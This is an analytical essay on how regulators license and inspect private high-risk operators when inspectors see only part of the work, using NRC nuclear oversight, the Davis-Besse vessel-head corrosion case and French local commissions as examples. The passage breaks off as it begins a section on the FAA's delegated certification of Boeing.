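# Licensing and inspecting private high-risk developers when inspectors cannot see everything

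## How licensing and inspection work, and what limits an inspector's view

Governments usually control dangerous work by private companies through licensing and inspection. A licence is the official permission a company needs to carry on an activity, such as running a reactor. The regulator can attach conditions to the licence, and can suspend or withdraw it. Inspectors check whether the operator, meaning the company that holds the licence or must admit inspectors, keeps to those conditions. The model case is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors and inspects them with its own staff. Interest has since spread to artificial intelligence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketched separate licences for the data centre, for training an advanced model and for releasing it.

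A licence gives the regulator power over an operator before any harm occurs, whereas liability law applies afterwards. But operators may ignore licence conditions unless the regulator checks compliance and can punish violations with fines, orders to stop work or loss of the licence. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that in the year after a regulator fined a plant for water pollution, the violation rate across the whole state fell by about two-thirds. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant, apparently because the fine changed their operators' beliefs about the regulator. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. That result is weak evidence about licence suspension, which involves no fine but stops the operator's income.

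### Who does the checking

In commission-style inspection, a standing regulator grants the licence, enforces its conditions and employs the inspectors. It may station some of them permanently at one operator's site as resident inspectors. In delegated inspection, the operator's own employees carry out the checks on the regulator's behalf. A third-party auditor is a firm or institute, separate from both the operator and the regulator, that checks the operator and reports on it. Under self-reporting, the operator measures its own conduct and sends in the results.

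These arrangements trade knowledge against independence. An operator's engineer knows the plant better than any visitor but depends on the operator for a salary. An outside auditor doesn't work for the plant but could lose the operator as a client. Self-reporting can cover every hour of the year, but its accuracy depends on how honestly the operator keeps its records. Real regimes mix these arrangements. For example, a government inspector relies on self-reporting when reading the operator's logbooks, whatever the regime is officially called.

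### What inspectors cannot see

Access is limited whenever inspectors cannot observe, test or ask about part of what the operator does. The most common cause is a shortage of inspectors. In *Inspection Games over Time*, a monograph that grew out of work on nuclear safeguards, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) assume that an inspectorate has only enough resources for partial verification. For example, Florida law required two hygiene inspections of each restaurant a year, and administrative rules required three. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that in most years between 2003 and 2010 the average restaurant got fewer than two, and that 20 to 40% of restaurants got only one.

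Timing also limits what inspectors see. Inspectors who must book a visit, or who always come in the same month, see the site as the operator has prepared it. Even those with a right of surprise entry tend to come in working hours. Avenhaus and Krieger remark that access at 2:17 on a Sunday morning may be refused or impossible. When a regulator delegates checks, it is not present for them and sees only the paperwork.

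Some limits on what inspectors can see are legal. A foreign government may forbid inspectors to enter or to take documents away. The operator may lawfully withhold confidential business information (trade secrets and other commercial facts) from the public and sometimes from inspectors. Where an outside auditor does the work, the operator can influence the result by choosing an auditor who is unlikely to be difficult. It can also keep editorial control, the power to change, redact or block what the auditor publishes, so the public may learn little even if the auditor has seen everything.

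### Why an operator complies, and why it conceals

Most operators obey most rules most of the time. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of inspection, treats inspected parties as violators in its models but acknowledges that they behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Operators have commercial reasons to comply. The licence is often worth far more than any one shortcut, an accident wrecks the operator's own equipment, and customers and insurers dislike scandal.

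Operators have reasons to hide things from inspectors. Safety work costs money, and if an inspector finds a fault, the operator loses money to downtime and may face more visits. Heyes (1994) argued that firms therefore partly determine their own chance of being caught, since companies had found various ways to make themselves harder for environmental inspectors to inspect. An operator with nothing illegal to hide may also keep inspectors away from a process that its competitors would like to copy. An inspector who is kept out cannot easily tell which motive the operator has.

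### The chance of finding a fault

A little arithmetic shows how much a partial view can catch. Suppose inspectors see a share *c* of an operator's activities, and recognise a fault with probability *r* when they look at an activity that shows it. Suppose also that the fault shows in *n* activities. For any one of those activities the chance of a catch is *c* times *r*. The chance of a miss is 1 − *cr*, and the chance of missing all *n* times is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So

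chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *cr*)^*n*

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, used the same expression, with a single probability in place of *cr*, for the chance that a person who commits *n* offences is convicted at least once.

If inspectors see 5% of activities and recognise half of the faults in front of them, *cr* is 0.025. The chance of detecting a fault that shows in 20 activities is then 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. If the inspectors recognised every fault they saw, it would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Doubling the share of activities they see, from 5% to 10%, would have the same effect, because only the product of the two numbers matters. Rarity reduces the chance of detection most. With the original inspectors, a fault that shows in three activities instead of 20 has a 7% chance of being detected. Stigler drew the corollary for crime that offenders who act seldom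 and for large sums have an advantage.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the formula to yearly audits of companies that hold personal data. An auditor who checks 8 of 20 controls, and detects a deficiency in a checked control with probability 0.8, has a 32% chance of catching a given deficient control in one audit and about 69% over three. The book recommends improving detection and targeting instead of adding auditors. That may well be right, but the formula alone does not show it, because checking ten controls with the same 0.8 detection probability is as effective as checking eight perfectly. The case for better detection depends on cost, since an automated check costs almost nothing to repeat.

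The formula also assumes that each look is an independent chance to find the fault, but inspectors have habits. Suppose that *r* is one half because half of the inspectors always recognise this kind of fault and the other half never do. If a single inspector covers the site, the chance of detection in the first example drops from 40% to 32%, since the wrong inspector can look 20 times and miss the fault every time. The Florida records suggest that this is a real problem. Jin and Lee found large differences between inspectors in how many violations they reported and in which of the 55 items they cited most. An inspector new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than a returning one. After adjustment for differences in inspectors' standards, new inspectors still reported 13 to 18% more than the previous inspector had on their second visit. Jin and Lee attributed this mainly to closer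 attention.

A worse problem is that the operator can exploit gaps in what inspectors see. The number *c* is an average over all activities, and it gives the right chance of detection only if the fault is as likely to be in an activity that inspectors see as in one they don't. An operator who knows which 5% they will look at can keep that 5% in order and neglect the rest. For the activities that contain the fault, *c* is then zero, and so is the chance of detection, whether the fault appears 20 times or 2,000. Avenhaus and Krieger separate inspection from quality control because an operator, unlike a defective machine part, can deliberately avoid detection.

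### When the threat of a penalty is enough

Inspection does most of its work if the operator decides not to violate in the first place. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary economic choice, in which people break a rule if they expect to do better by breaking it. For an operator who cares only about the expected sum of money, the condition for deterrence is

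probability of detection × penalty > gain from violating

If an operator saves $2 million by skipping a repair and the chance of detection is 40%, the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter this. If the chance is 64%, a little over $3.1 million is enough. Actual penalties can be far too small to deter on their own. In Florida, a fine followed 1.6% of regular restaurant inspections and averaged $861, so the expected fine per visit was about $14. Jin and Lee nonetheless concluded that restaurants adjusted their compliance to the inspector they expected, so something besides the fine must have influenced them.

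Several obstacles limit how far large fines can replace inspections. Fines are cheaper than inspectors, so the condition seems to favour very few inspections and enormous penalties. Becker concluded that, for offenders who are indifferent to risk, society loses least if the probability of punishment falls towards zero and the fine rises to match. But he allowed that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is harsh. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. Stigler objected that a maximum penalty for small offences removes the reason to stop at small ones. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Likewise, if an operator would lose its licence for any fault, one that is already hiding a fault loses nothing more by adding a second.

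### Inspection as a game

The deterrence condition takes the probability of detection as given. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys mathematical models in which the inspector has too few inspections to cover everything, and each side considers what the other might do when choosing its own actions.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the simplest version of the game. If the inspector always came, the operator would always comply and inspecting would be a waste of money, but if the inspector never came, the operator would violate and inspecting would be worthwhile. No fixed choice is stable, so both sides end up randomising. The inspector must come just often enough to leave the operator indifferent between complying and violating. If a visit always uncovers the violation,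 that probability is the operator's gain from violating divided by the penalty, or 40% for a $2 million gain and a $5 million penalty. The operator violates just often enough to leave the inspector indifferent between visiting and staying away. If a visit costs the regulator $100,000 and catching a violation is worth $1 million to it, the operator violates 10% of the time.

Doubling the penalty to $10 million leaves violations at 10%, because the inspector comes half as often. Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that this result is an artefact of the static model. In their simulations, where finite groups of offenders and inspectors copy whoever is doing better, high penalties tended to eliminate violations. But when inspectors were extremely scarce, neither the penalty nor the gain from violating affected the outcome.

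A standing regulator has a simpler solution. It can fix the inspection programme in advance and not cut it when violations fall, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analysed this approach for an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover and an operator who can see each visit happen. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the operator acts legally as long as any visits remain.

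The smallest case shows why randomness helps. Suppose there are two periods and one visit, and the operator gains 1 from a single violation but loses 1 if caught. An operator who knows the date of the visit violates in the other period and gains 1 for certain. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector should instead visit in the first period with probability one third and otherwise in the second. An operator who violates in the first period then has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 1, for an average gain of one third. An operator who waits does no better, because there is only a one-third chance that the visit has already happened and it can safely violate in the second period. Otherwise the visit is still to come, so the operator complies and gains nothing. Unpredictability thus cuts the expected gain by two-thirds without any extra inspections. A coin toss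 would work less well because it makes an early visit more likely, and an early visit leaves the second period uninspected.

Choosing inspection dates at random helps only if the company cannot see them in advance. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes a random schedule that the company gets to see from a public lottery whose draw stays private. Companies can also learn about their inspector without a leak. In the model of *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm does not know whether its inspector has any working capacity, and judges this from whether audits take place.

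The best evidence that this matters outside the models comes from *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field experiment on the illegal sale of hake. The researchers varied how often inspectors visited markets and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule, then sent mystery shoppers to check what vendors were selling. When visits were both frequent and predictable, vendors learned the schedule and hid their fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other arrangement. Fish are easier to hide than a power company's pump, so the effect may not be as large in heavy industry, but any operator who can keep track of visits could learn a schedule in the same way.

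Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, pointed out that when police are few, telling drivers where they are can work better than keeping it secret. If officers can watch only one road in 20 and don't reveal which, the expected fine may be too small to slow anyone down, whereas announcing the road at least makes that road safe. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, they do better to keep their positions secret. A regulator with very few inspectors might therefore reasonably announce that it will always check the one valve that matters most, although its inspections would then no longer deter violations elsewhere.

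### Why a count of violations is hard to read

The number of violations a regulator publishes is not a reliable measure of safety, because it depends on two unknowns: how many violations there were, and the detection rate, which is the share of them that inspection found. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) illustrates this with an example in which the share of people who offend is 1 minus the probability of detection. If inspectors catch 20% of offenders under lax monitoring, 80% of people offend and 16% of the population is caught. If they catch 80% of offenders under strict monitoring, 20% of people offend and 16% of the population is again caught, although there is four times as much misconduct under lax monitoring.

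A superior who can see only the count cannot reward strict inspectors over lax ones, so inspectors will be strict or lax, whichever takes less effort, unless they care about the violations themselves. Stigler similarly complained that enforcement agencies often sought many easy cases to make their record look better.

Better tools push the count up in the same way. Jin and Lee reported in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* that when Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of some 1,000 possible violations, the number they detected rose by 11%. The statistics would have looked much the same if the kitchens had become dirtier. A steady count can be just as hard to interpret. In 1991 the *Los Angeles Times* published a review of nuclear power enforcement records, *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties*, which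 found that the yearly number of penalised violations had stayed fairly constant, while industry and government officials said that conditions had improved over the decade. Both could be true if inspectors had become more thorough, but the count could also have stayed constant because conditions had not improved.

Separating how many violations occurred from how many the inspector missed requires more information than the count of recorded violations. That information can come from a second inspector at the same site, which is in effect what the Florida comparison of new and returning inspectors provides, or from a statistical model that allows for missed violations. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applies such a model to more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections and finds that inspectors differed significantly in how much they detected,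 with some clearly underperforming. A reactor's clean record could therefore mean either that it had few violations that year or that its inspector missed them.

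## Nuclear power plants in the United States: inspectors on site who see a sample of the work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. They can watch the control room, sit in on the operator's meetings and read its maintenance reports. Their main limit is the size of the job. A plant runs day and night, and its staff write several hundred reports a month about problems that need attention, far more than a few inspectors can follow up.

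### From the licence to the shutdown order

An NRC licence allows a company to run a reactor for up to 40 years, and the agency can renew it for up to 20 more at a time. Technical specifications set detailed limits for each plant, such as how much cooling water may leak before the operator must act. *Nuclear Power* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC checks that operators keep to their licences. The NRC does most of this checking through the Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in 2000.

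After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC decided to station at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It moves them to a different plant every seven years. If nuclear inspectors are like Florida's restaurant inspectors, the new ones should find more violations. Specialists from four regional offices also visit to examine particular areas, such as fire safety.

Every plant receives a minimum programme of baseline inspections, however good its record. In 2013 the programme consisted of 46 procedures, which inspectors carried out at intervals of three months to three years. They examine a sample of the activities listed in each procedure, favouring equipment whose failure could start an accident or make one worse. The NRC began to permit unannounced inspections as a result of events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, according to *NRC's Restart Actions Appear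 Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a GAO report. The NRC had shut the plant down in 1987 after discovering control room staff asleep on duty.

Operators also voluntarily report figures every quarter on 17 performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, writes the reporting guidance with comments from the NRC. Inspectors check the figures for accuracy.

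When an NRC inspector notices a problem, the inspector first decides whether the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the failure. If so, the inspector and regional staff decide whether it is more than minor. The NRC does not grade minor problems, though the operator must still fix them. Anything more serious becomes a finding, and the NRC gives it a colour based on how much it raised the risk of damage to the reactor core or a release of radiation. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red mark increasing significance. The performance indicators use the same four colours.

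The colours determine how much extra inspection a reactor gets. A reactor with all green results gets only the baseline programme. A single white result brings a further inspection to check that the operator has dealt with the cause. Two whites in the same area of safety, or one yellow, bring a broader inspection in which the NRC assesses for itself how far the problem extends. After a red result, or several yellows, a team may spend months examining whether the reactor can continue to operate. As a further step, the NRC can change, suspend or revoke the licence.

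If an operator finds a green problem itself and is already correcting it, the NRC leaves the problem out of its assessment. This weakens the usual motive to hide small faults. The NRC doesn't automatically do the same for faults that become obvious without anyone looking for them, such as an oil leak that leaves a pool on the floor beside a generator.

Fines play a small part in enforcement. The NRC does not normally impose them for violations handled through the Reactor Oversight Process, but it may do so if a violation was wilful, had actual safety consequences or interfered with regulation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that in fiscal year 2003 the NRC proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two operators that had failed to give it complete and accurate information. Losing permission to operate is a much bigger threat, but by then the NRC had ordered an operating plant to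 shut down only once in 28 years, at Peach Bottom.

### How much inspectors see, and how much they recognise

The best-known estimate of how much inspectors see comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has often criticised the NRC. It says the NRC once asked its senior managers what percentage of a plant's tests, maintenance tasks and other activities inspectors witness or otherwise evaluate in a year, and they answered 5%. This is a second-hand report of what managers believed, so the figure is only a rough guide.

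The group extrapolated from this figure that inspectors, who made 846 green findings in 2011, might have made another 16,074 if they had examined everything. This estimate holds only if the other 95% of activities contain faults at the same rate. The rate elsewhere could well be higher, because inspectors choose the equipment that matters most for safety and operators probably take more care over it. But a fault elsewhere is also less likely to be serious enough to count as a finding.

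The group's better argument is that a finding can reveal failures beyond the fault itself. The NRC requires operators to use trained workers and written procedures, to have a second worker verify certain steps, to test equipment after maintenance and to audit the results, rather than trying to verify every valve itself. If an inspector then finds a badly maintained valve, all of those safeguards have failed, and the operator should fix them as well as the valve. On this view, a 5% sample can reveal a good deal about the other 95%, if the same safeguards cover both and the NRC follows up the cause. The NRC does some of this follow-up. If four findings at a plant within a year share a cause, such as staff not following procedures, it can open a wider issue with the operator. If the issue is still open in the third half-yearly assessment, the NRC typically asks for an independent review of the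 plant's safety culture, meaning the priority that its managers and staff give to safety.

Inspecting a sample helps only if inspectors recognise the faults in it. GAO reported that NRC inspections found 12,170 violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, but that total excludes any violations the inspectors missed. Feinstein used a statistical model to try to estimate the missed violations, and found that some inspectors detected much less than others.

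Data from one plant with one inspector cannot show how many violations went unrecorded. With data from many plants and inspectors, a researcher can assume that some facts, such as a reactor's design, affect only how many violations occur, while others, such as the inspector's identity, affect only how many are detected. Feinstein's model also allowed for violations that persist between inspections, since an inspector may record a fault as new when a colleague missed it months earlier. He used the model to rank plants by their tendency to violate and to study how undetected violations were related to abnormal events.

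Such estimates depend heavily on the model. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, objected that Feinstein had made strong assumptions about the distribution of unobserved factors, and that economic theory gave no reason to prefer those assumptions to others. The finding that inspectors differ is probably more reliable than Feinstein's other findings, because a simpler analysis of the Florida restaurant records showed the same thing.

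NRC regions also differ in how many problems they record. In a 2013 review, GAO compared low-level findings across the four regions. These are green findings and the least severe category of violation.

| 2000–2012 | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Low-level findings | 2,518 | 1,885 | 3,148 | 3,225 |
| Findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
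| Findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Average years in operation | 33.9 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| Reactors belonging to a multi-plant fleet | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |

The West had the fewest reactors and the most findings, with 2.7 times as many per reactor as the Southeast. NRC officials suggested that inspection hours, reactor age and ownership might explain the difference. The West had the fewest inspection hours in total and the youngest reactors, so it would not be expected to have more findings on either count. It also had more than twice as many findings per inspection hour as the Southeast. Ownership fits the pattern better, because a company with several plants often applies the lesson of a finding at one plant to all of them, and almost every reactor in the Southeast belonged to such a company.

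The other possibility is that the regions applied different standards. Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, told GAO that their region pursued low-level findings more aggressively. They also said that some regional managers interpreted "more than minor" differently, and that regions could record several problems as one finding or as separate findings. The number of more serious findings varied less between regions. If western plants had really been so much worse, that number should have been higher there too, so my best guess is that differences in recording practice explain much of the gap.

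The evidence is not conclusive, because headquarters staff help to grade the serious findings and may reduce regional differences. GAO recommended that the NRC analyse the causes, and the agency agreed.

Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, also found that plants far from a regional office tend to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the emergency training scores of plant staff by 0.3 percentage points. This improvement is tiny, but they estimated that it would avoid about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue across the industry. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that distant plants also had more safety incidents, even though resident inspectors were there every day.

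### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor vessel. Inspectors had seen signs of the problem for years. In a 2004 report, GAO called the cavity the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

The lid, or vessel head, is a cap of carbon steel six inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining. Vertical tubes pass through it and hold cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. If a tube cracks, the escaping water usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do not corrode steel. But acid that stays liquid can corrode carbon steel quickly, at up to four inches a year according to a 1987 industry study. In 1988 the NRC asked operators to set up programmes to control this corrosion.

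At Davis-Besse, the signs began in 1998. Cooling water leakage from unidentified sources rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. The operator, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, and NRC inspectors judged its efforts effective in a report, but leakage then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, well above the old level. Boric acid was also building up inside the containment building. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers there before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but the monitors clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. The filters also collected rust particles, which meant carbon steel was corroding somewhere.

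The clearest sign appeared while the plant was shut for refuelling in 2000. A FirstEnergy official said that he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not recall the report or the photographs but had no reason to doubt the official. He told GAO that he would not have considered the condition significant because he did not know what rust and boric acid might indicate. He also said he assumed FirstEnergy would deal with the vessel head before restarting. The second resident inspector, who reviewed all such reports, did not recall this one either. FirstEnergy recorded the cleaning as complete, but workers had left some deposits behind because the restart schedule limited how much they could do.

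Several things kept the inspectors from becoming alarmed. Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse always stayed within the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the crack beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Information also failed to reach the people in the NRC who needed it. The regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's work during the 2000 refuelling didn't know about the agency's own bulletins and letters on boric acid corrosion. Staff did not routinely pass on information that they considered unimportant, so the signs never reached a specialist who might have understood them. The new Reactor Oversight Process made this worse. From 2000, it limited inspection reports to problems of more than minor significance, so the leakage no longer appeared in them.

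FirstEnergy's good reputation also reduced scrutiny. The NRC consistently rated the operator a good performer, and Davis-Besse received only green ratings after the colour system began in 2000. Regional managers spent much less time in their assessment meetings on plants with good ratings, and they were sending staff to other plants in the region that had known problems. The post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for nearly all of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which cut inspection hours there. The good rating partly sustained itself, because fewer inspections gave the NRC fewer chances to find problems that would lower it. GAO thought inspectors might not have pursued the signs even if every post had been filled.

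A second chance came in 2001, when inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around the tubes that could cause a tube to break off. In August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. An inspection required shutting the reactor down, and FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002.

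NRC staff had good grounds to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of its own tubes, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. In September staff judged that the plant failed to meet four of the five safety principles they were using to assess the request. The agency drafted a shutdown order, but according to GAO, officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the reactor down. The NRC then accepted FirstEnergy's offer to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign a particular operator to start emergency cooling in an accident, and shut down by 16 February.

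After the shutdown, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found three cracked tubes, roughly what NRC staff had predicted. It also found a cavity that nobody had predicted, where acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel. Only the lining, less than a third of an inch thick, still held back the reactor's pressurised water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. The agency's preliminary estimate was that the head could have lasted another two to 13 months. If the head and the backup safety systems had both failed, the core would probably have melted.

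The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The operator replaced the vessel head and the plant's management, and the NRC required an independent assessment of safety culture every year for five years. The risk of a large commercial loss had not led FirstEnergy to inspect the vessel head carefully enough. For more than a decade it had put off a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect, mainly because of cost, so its staff had to inspect and clean the head through openings of five by seven inches.

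### The NRC's reply

The NRC (2004) accepted that its oversight should have picked up some of the changes at the plant, but it had several objections to GAO's account. The main one was that GAO had ignored how heavily the agency must rely on operators for information. Regulations require that information to be complete and accurate, but some of what FirstEnergy supplied in 2001 conflicted with what an NRC task force later found. This is a fair point about the delayed shutdown, but it explains little of the earlier failure. The task force thought that with correct information in autumn 2001, the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner. But the agency knew about the leakage, clogged filters and rust, which had been visible since 1998 and 1999.

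GAO and the NRC also disagreed about the risk of letting the plant keep running. Both started from an NRC calculation that possible tube failure added about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the frequency of core damage, or roughly one chance in 18,500 per year of operation. GAO found that this exceeded the NRC's guidelines. The NRC replied that it had never considered letting the plant run for a year. The extension lasted about seven weeks, or 0.13 of a year, which brought the added risk down to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, within the guidelines.

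Whichever number is right, the calculation left out the corrosion that made the plant dangerous, and GAO's consultants called the estimate too low for that reason. The NRC answered that any risk assessment assumes the operator has given complete and accurate information, and that its staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the vessel head. The six similar reactors with leaks had shown only small amounts of dry crystals and no corrosion. The agency correctly added that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same cavity, but the delay still meant running a badly weakened reactor for several more weeks.

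GAO wanted specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC considered its existing rules sufficient in the vast majority of cases and thought senior managers should decide the unusual ones. It also denied that a lack of legal grounds had kept it from issuing the shutdown order. The decision not to issue it therefore looks more like a choice to accept the risk than a result of the legal constraints GAO described.

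GAO and the NRC also disagreed about whether inspectors should assess safety culture. GAO argued that patterns in an operator's behaviour could give early warning. The NRC called such assessments subjective and said that direct involvement in safety culture would draw it into managing the plants. Yet it had made safety culture a condition of restarting Davis-Besse, and by 2013 it was asking operators with persistent problems to commission independent reviews.

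### Peer reviewers and local commissions

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) examines American plants in addition to the NRC. The industry founded this nonprofit after Three Mile Island, and every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. It sets performance objectives, trains staff and evaluates each plant about every two years. GAO reported that it had carried out nearly 1,200 evaluations by 2013. INPO gives its reports to the operator in confidence, and its chief executive has argued that this makes discussions of problems more open. INPO cannot suspend a licence, so it relies on peer pressure. It also has some financial influence, because the industry's collective insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

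Operators may well answer reviewers more frankly in confidence than they would answer a regulator, since their answers won't be used as evidence for a public finding. But confidentiality also means that outsiders cannot judge how good the reviews are. INPO visits each plant every two years, so it must have evaluated Davis-Besse at least once while the vessel head was corroding, and the damage continued.

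France has tried the opposite approach, in which local people monitor the plants and publicise what they learn. Since 2006, it has required every department with a nuclear power plant to have a local information commission. At least half of a commission's members are elected officials, and the rest include environmental campaigners, plant workers' unions and people with relevant expertise. The commission meets plant managers and the safety authority at least twice a year and receives an account of safety events at the plant. It can hire experts and inform the press, but it cannot punish anyone. Bizet and colleagues studied whether better-funded commissions changed what managers did.

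French managers must report safety events to the national regulator. During inspections, the regulator's staff also check the paperwork on events that managers judged too minor to report. In the study's model, a manager weighs the cost of reporting an event, such as repairs or a lower bonus, against the expected penalty for hiding it. More scrutiny raises that penalty, which should lead managers to prevent more events and to report a larger share of those that still occur. The total number of reports could therefore rise or fall.

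To separate these effects, the researchers looked at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers cannot hide because electricity output drops at once. They also looked at production lost to breakdowns and extended maintenance, as a rough measure of care. Their data covered 234 reactor-years at 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015. Better-funded commissions had no significant effect on automatic shutdowns or lost production, but they increased the number of reported events. Reports rose by about 1% for every extra €1,000 or €2,000 in a commission's annual budget, depending on the statistical model. The researchers concluded that managers had become more honest without running their plants more safely.

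The result needs some caution because the positive effect appears only after a correction for the possibility that budgets respond to conditions at the plant. In the raw data, reactors with the best-funded commissions reported fewer events, about 10.6 a year against 13.5 for those with the smallest budgets. The correction uses errors in local governments' revenue forecasts, which shift the commissions' budgets for reasons that should have nothing to do with reactor safety. There was also some sign of better safety, since unplanned uses of emergency safeguard systems fell. But a later version with records going back to 1978, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, 2020), again found more compliance with reporting rules and little or no direct effect on safety.

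Any regulator that depends on operators' figures as much as the NRC does would benefit from more honest reporting, and getting it seems to cost little. In its report for 2022, the French regulator, ASN, put its own support for the commissions and their national federation at about €1.25 million a year.

### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to reduce its baseline inspection programme. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, baseline inspection hours will fall by 38%. That figure includes savings from 2025 and changes to security inspections that were still only proposed. Under the staff plan behind the vote, reported in Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), annual inspection hours at a typical reactor would fall from 2,018 to 1,245.

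The NRC argues that the plants have improved since 2000 and that several kinds of inspection take many hours but produce few findings or safety benefits. It says operators now have strong practices in emergency preparedness, radiation protection and security. It also cited the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which made efficiency part of the agency's mission, and a 2025 executive order from President Trump that required the agency to revise the oversight process. Each plant will keep both of its resident inspectors, who will take over some work from visiting regional teams. Inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough.

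Before the vote, the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) quoted an NRC employee who said that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, because the industry takes safety seriously, but feared that inspectors would overlook things and that more staff would leave. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said that a reduction was not wrong in itself but needed careful evaluation. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, was more worried about political influence. The White House can now review the agency's safety rules, and she said that the United States no longer had an independent nuclear regulator.

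The NRC may be right that many of these hours achieve little. But a low number of findings is weak evidence for this, because inspectors may have been missing faults, or their presence may have been keeping operators careful. If the share of activities that inspectors see fell in proportion to their hours, from 5% to about 3%, the chance of catching a fault that shows in 20 activities would drop from 40% to 27%, again assuming that inspectors recognise half of the faults they see. The loss should be smaller if the NRC has chosen the least useful inspections to cut.

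The new programme keeps the resident inspectors but reduces visits by regional specialists. This could be a problem because the residents at Davis-Besse had access to the evidence but lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret it. It will also be hard to tell from the NRC's statistics whether the cuts do harm, because the agency is changing how it assesses the significance of findings. It expects to document fewer findings of very low significance as a result, so the count would fall even if conditions at the plants stayed the same.

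## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration: checks delegated to the company's employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has far too few people to check every part of a new airliner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar shortage, and its own inspectors check a sample. The FAA instead lets aircraft makers' employees do most of the checks on its behalf. Those employees can see almost everything inside their companies, but the FAA learns only what they and their managers pass on.

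### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An aircraft maker needs several licences. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a factory to build aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. To get a type certificate, the company submits certification plans setting out how it will show that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA must find that the company has shown this before it issues the certificate.

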